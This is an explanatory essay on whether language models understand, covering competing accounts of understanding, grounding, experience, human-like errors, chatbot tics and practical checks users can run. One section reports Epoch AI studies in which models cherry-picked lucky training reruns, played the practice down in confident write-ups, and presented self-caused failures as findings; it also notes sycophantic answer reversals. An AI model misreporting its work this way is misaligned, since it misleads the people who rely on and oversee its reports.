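Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps them solve problems that take many steps. Millière and Buckner are cautious about this reasoning. They cite studies in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and in which training on invalid or nonsensical steps sometimes improved results. Readers therefore can't take a model's clear account of how it reached its answer at face value, any more than they can other fluent text.

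## Where the two views part and what would decide between them

Two people can agree about everything a language model does, and about everything researchers have found inside it, and still disagree about whether it understands anything. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, illustrate this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One is a look-up table, a finite list of times and observed distances. The other is an equation from Newtonian physics:

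d = ½ × g × t²

In the equation, d is the distance, t is the time, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, the table gives the right answer 83% of the time and the equation 76%. The equation does worse because it leaves out air resistance, which affected the observations in the table.

Some invented figures, with distances in metres, show how this can happen. Suppose the object is a ball that the air slows noticeably, and an answer counts as right if it is within 5% of the actual distance.

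| Time | Actual fall | Look-up table | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 seconds | 10.8 | No entry | 11.0 |
| 2 seconds | 18.9 | 18.9 | 19.6 |
| 3 seconds | 40.6 | 40.6 | 44.1 |

The equation is 9% too high at three seconds, and the table has no entry for one and a half seconds. Each therefore scores three out of four, but the table would score higher than the equation on a test with more long falls at whole seconds.

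Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree that the table scored 83% and the equation 76%. Dr Benchmark thinks a system's score is at least part of its understanding, so the table understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks the score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and favours the equation because it contains the relationship between time and distance. Running the same test again wouldn't settle their disagreement, since they already agree about the result.

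Chen and colleagues call Dr Decode's account model-based and Dr Benchmark's ability-based. Either scientist could add a requirement about history (the system must have had the right kind of contact with its subject) or about experience (it must have felt something relevant). Much of the dispute over language models mixes up these four criteria. The octopus argument is mainly about history, the Othello experiments are about internal models, and the Lean proofs are about ability, so each side can find the other's best evidence irrelevant.

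### Whether performance is understanding or a sign of it

Someone who cares only about performance doesn't have to prefer the table. If both systems are asked how far the ball would fall in two seconds on the Moon, where g is about 1.6 m/s², the equation gives 3.2 metres, while the table has no answer. The philosopher James Woodward connects understanding with the ability to answer such "what if things had been different?" questions. After a wider test that included them, Dr Benchmark could switch to the equation and keep the ability-based account.

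The model-based account has its own difficulty, because it seems to depend on performance too. If a student kept misapplying Newton's law of gravitation, we would hesitate to say that the student understood it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in the student's brain. So an internal model seems to count as understanding only if the system uses it.

For real systems, the two kinds of evidence often support the same conclusion. The models that gave taxi directions in Manhattan had an incoherent street map, and they also failed when researchers forced detours. The two accounts would diverge completely only for two systems that gave the same answers to every possible question by different means. No experiment on their answers could decide between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode. But the standard example of such a system is Block's table of conversations, which nobody could build.

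Developers can also train a system to do well on a particular test, which is the more practical problem. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Whichever account is right, a high score on a public benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on questions that nobody had seen when training ended.

### Whether words need contact with the world

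Suppose an image-recognition system labels a picture "class 949". The label doesn't include the word "strawberry", but the training pictures for that class were of strawberries, and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. On a history-based view, facts like these help determine what the system has understood.

Another of Chen and colleagues' examples shows why this view is hard to test. An AI therapist learns about a patient called Alex over many conversations. A second Alex has never used the system, but is so similar that the same number of conversations with them would have left the system in exactly the same state. If the system understands only the first Alex, that is entirely because of its past conversations with them. Records would show which Alex the system had met, which no test of its current state could reveal, but they couldn't show whether that history matters.

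Researchers could test the weaker claim that contact with the world makes systems more capable. They could train one model on text alone and another on text with pictures or a robot's movements, then ask both about physical situations that people rarely describe in writing. They would have to match the two models' training, since more data of any kind might help.

Evidence on training with text written by models is mixed. Chen and colleagues note that such text can improve a system's performance even though it weakens the connection to real events. But repeated training on models' own output can cause "model collapse", an irreversible failure in which the system no longer reflects the original data. So some connection to the world seems to matter for performance, although it can come indirectly, through other people's writing. If a model trained only on text answered every physical question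 as well as a model with a more direct connection to the world, someone who still denied that it understood would be relying on a definition of understanding, and more evidence would be unlikely to change their mind.

### Whether understanding requires experience

Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter can presumably define the word, but her mother thinks she lacks the experience behind it. Mitchell and Krakauer make the same point with the example of a tickle. Requiring experience for understanding is more plausible for some subjects than for others, since it is hard to see what feeling someone would need to understand addition modulo 113.

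There is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine. A chatbot's reports of its feelings are poor evidence, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Even in people, the feeling of understanding is an unreliable guide to whether they understand.

If experience is part of what understanding means, no available evidence can settle whether a model understands. But Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may only be a cause of understanding. Perhaps a person has to experience love to form an accurate internal model of it, and understanding love is having that internal model. This version can be tested, because a system that had never grieved should make mistakes about grief that bereaved people don't make, for example about which remarks will comfort someone. If it made such predictions as well as they do, in situations unlike any in its training text, the case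 for requiring experience would be much weaker.

### Whether a machine's errors must resemble ours

When a law graduate passes the bar exam, examiners can usually assume that the graduate has studied for years and can apply the same rules to an unfamiliar client. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored in the top 10% on the exam. GPT-4 had no experience of legal practice, and its score may not have indicated the same ability to handle new cases.

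According to the potemkin argument, a human exam is sure to work only for machines that misunderstand things as people do. But an exam can still be informative about a system that makes very strange errors, if someone has checked how well passing it predicts later work. Suppose 100 people and 100 models pass an exam in contract law, and each then drafts a contract for an unusual deal. If 90 of the people and 60 of the models produce a sound contract, passing can still be evidence of a model's ability, but it is weaker evidence than it is for a person.

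The resemblance also matters to anyone supervising the work. A partner in a law firm knows which clauses junior lawyers tend to get wrong. A model might get all of those right and then define "delivery" in two incompatible ways, which the partner might not think to check.

Of the four disagreements, experiments are best able to settle this one. Researchers would give the same new problems to people and models, then see whether success at one task predicts success at another equally well in both groups. The answer could differ by subject, and they would have to repeat the work for new models. They would also need to compare the models with ordinary people rather than an idealised human, a mistake the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". The potemkin study could be criticised for the same mistake.

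Unusual errors might also reflect a different kind of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer raise this possibility for systems such as AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. They suggest that such systems suit problems that need vast amounts of recorded knowledge, while human understanding suits those with little data and clear causes. If so, a human exam would still be a poor test of the machine, but strange errors on it would not show that the machine understood nothing.

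### Write-ups that were better than the work

Two studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, show how far a confident account can differ from the work it describes. In October 2026, Epoch tested whether models could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper about this method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing method.

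On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from outside the rules of the task. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckier results. If scores follow a normal distribution from run to run, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described in detail methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, which made the problem harder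 to spot from the text.

This is good evidence that readers can't judge research by its write-up, but weaker evidence that the models didn't understand what they were doing. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it seems to have recognised the flaw it then played down. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Newer models that probably knew about the human method from their training still failed to match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out the idea.

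An example from another Epoch project looks more like a failure of understanding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models real tasks from Epoch's own work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who understood how the parts of the experiment fitted together would have suspected the token limit first, although a careless researcher might miss it too.

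The second study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), tested six newer models on such tasks. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. A summary can be accurate and readable in every sentence and still give a minor result the same weight as the main one, and a reader who hasn't seen the data is unlikely to notice.

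The models also rated their own output above better human work. They may have failed to recognise why the human work was better, or they may just have favoured familiar wording, as LLM judges often do. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

These tasks all come from one organisation, Epoch, which also set the standard. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So the same family of models can do one part of a researcher's job reliably and another badly, while writing equally fluently about both.

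### Whether tics show a lack of understanding

A critic might argue from the tics that chatbots don't understand what they write. Chatbots correct mistakes that nobody has made and praise every question as a great one, and someone who understood what they were writing would do neither.

This fails as an argument about the subject of the text. People use clichés too, and a third of the human contrasts in the Mandarin study were unneeded. A surgeon who begins every answer with "to be honest" may still operate well. Developers can also add or remove tics without much effect on what a model knows. The goblins that Bhalla and colleagues trained into a model are not a measure of how much chemistry it knows. One round of *Antislop* training removed most of the listed patterns from a Gemma model without lowering its general knowledge score.

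Repetition across conversations is particularly weak evidence that a chatbot lacks understanding. A person who tells everyone the same joke can notice that people have stopped laughing, but a chatbot usually can't see its other conversations, so it can't detect that it has opened a thousand of them with the same compliment.

An unneeded phrase within a single reply is more revealing. "Repotting isn't a chore, it's a fresh start" would make sense only if the user had complained about repotting. A writer avoids such a sentence by keeping track of what the reader has said, believes and needs, which is a skill in its own right. Chen and colleagues recommend naming exactly what a system is supposed to understand. Here, the sentence is some evidence that the model misjudged the user, but it has almost no bearing on whether the model understands roots.

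Even that conclusion may be too strong. In the Mandarin study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could identify unneeded contrasts but still preferred answers that contained them, so it seems to have had at least some of the skill without using it. Researchers could test this by asking a model to delete only the unneeded contrasts from its own answers, then having people who don't know the study's purpose check which ones it kept. If it usually chose well, the tic would be a habit the model can correct when asked. If it deleted useful and useless contrasts alike, the critic would have found a gap in its understanding of readers.

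### Checks on a fluent answer

A user can't examine a chatbot's activations, but can ask questions that would probably expose an answer that is merely plausible. The reply that blamed cramped roots for the drooping basil could be tested this way.

The user could begin by applying the explanation to a new case: "My mint is drooping too, but I moved it to a much bigger pot last week. Does it need another one?" Cramped roots are now an unlikely cause, so a good answer should suggest another, such as too much water or the shock of the move. Suppose a system that understands the subject gets nine in ten such cases right, and one that only sounds knowledgeable gets half. Three right answers would multiply the odds that the system understands the subject by 1.8³, or nearly 6, if the cases were different enough to count as independent.

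They could also change a premise. If the pot has no drainage holes, daily watering has probably left the basil standing in water, and the advice should change. The original reply told the user to look for roots poking out of the holes, so a good answer should also reflect that this check is no longer possible. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the pot's colour, should not change the advice. It is best to ask in a new conversation and in neutral words, because a model may reverse its answer just to agree with the user.

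Finally, the user could ask for a result they can verify. For the plant, they could ask what they should see if they lift it out of its pot. Roots circling tightly round the soil suggest a cramped pot, and soft brown ones suggest rot. For a calculation, they could ask for a short program and run it on a case with a known answer. For a legal claim, they could ask for the judgment and read the relevant passage. The result has to bear on the original question, since a program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing.

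Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is a much weaker check, because models tend to rate their own work favorably. Asking for a longer explanation is also much weaker, because longer explanations made people more confident but no more accurate in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. A chatbot that passes every check on the basil may still give bad advice about a mortgage.
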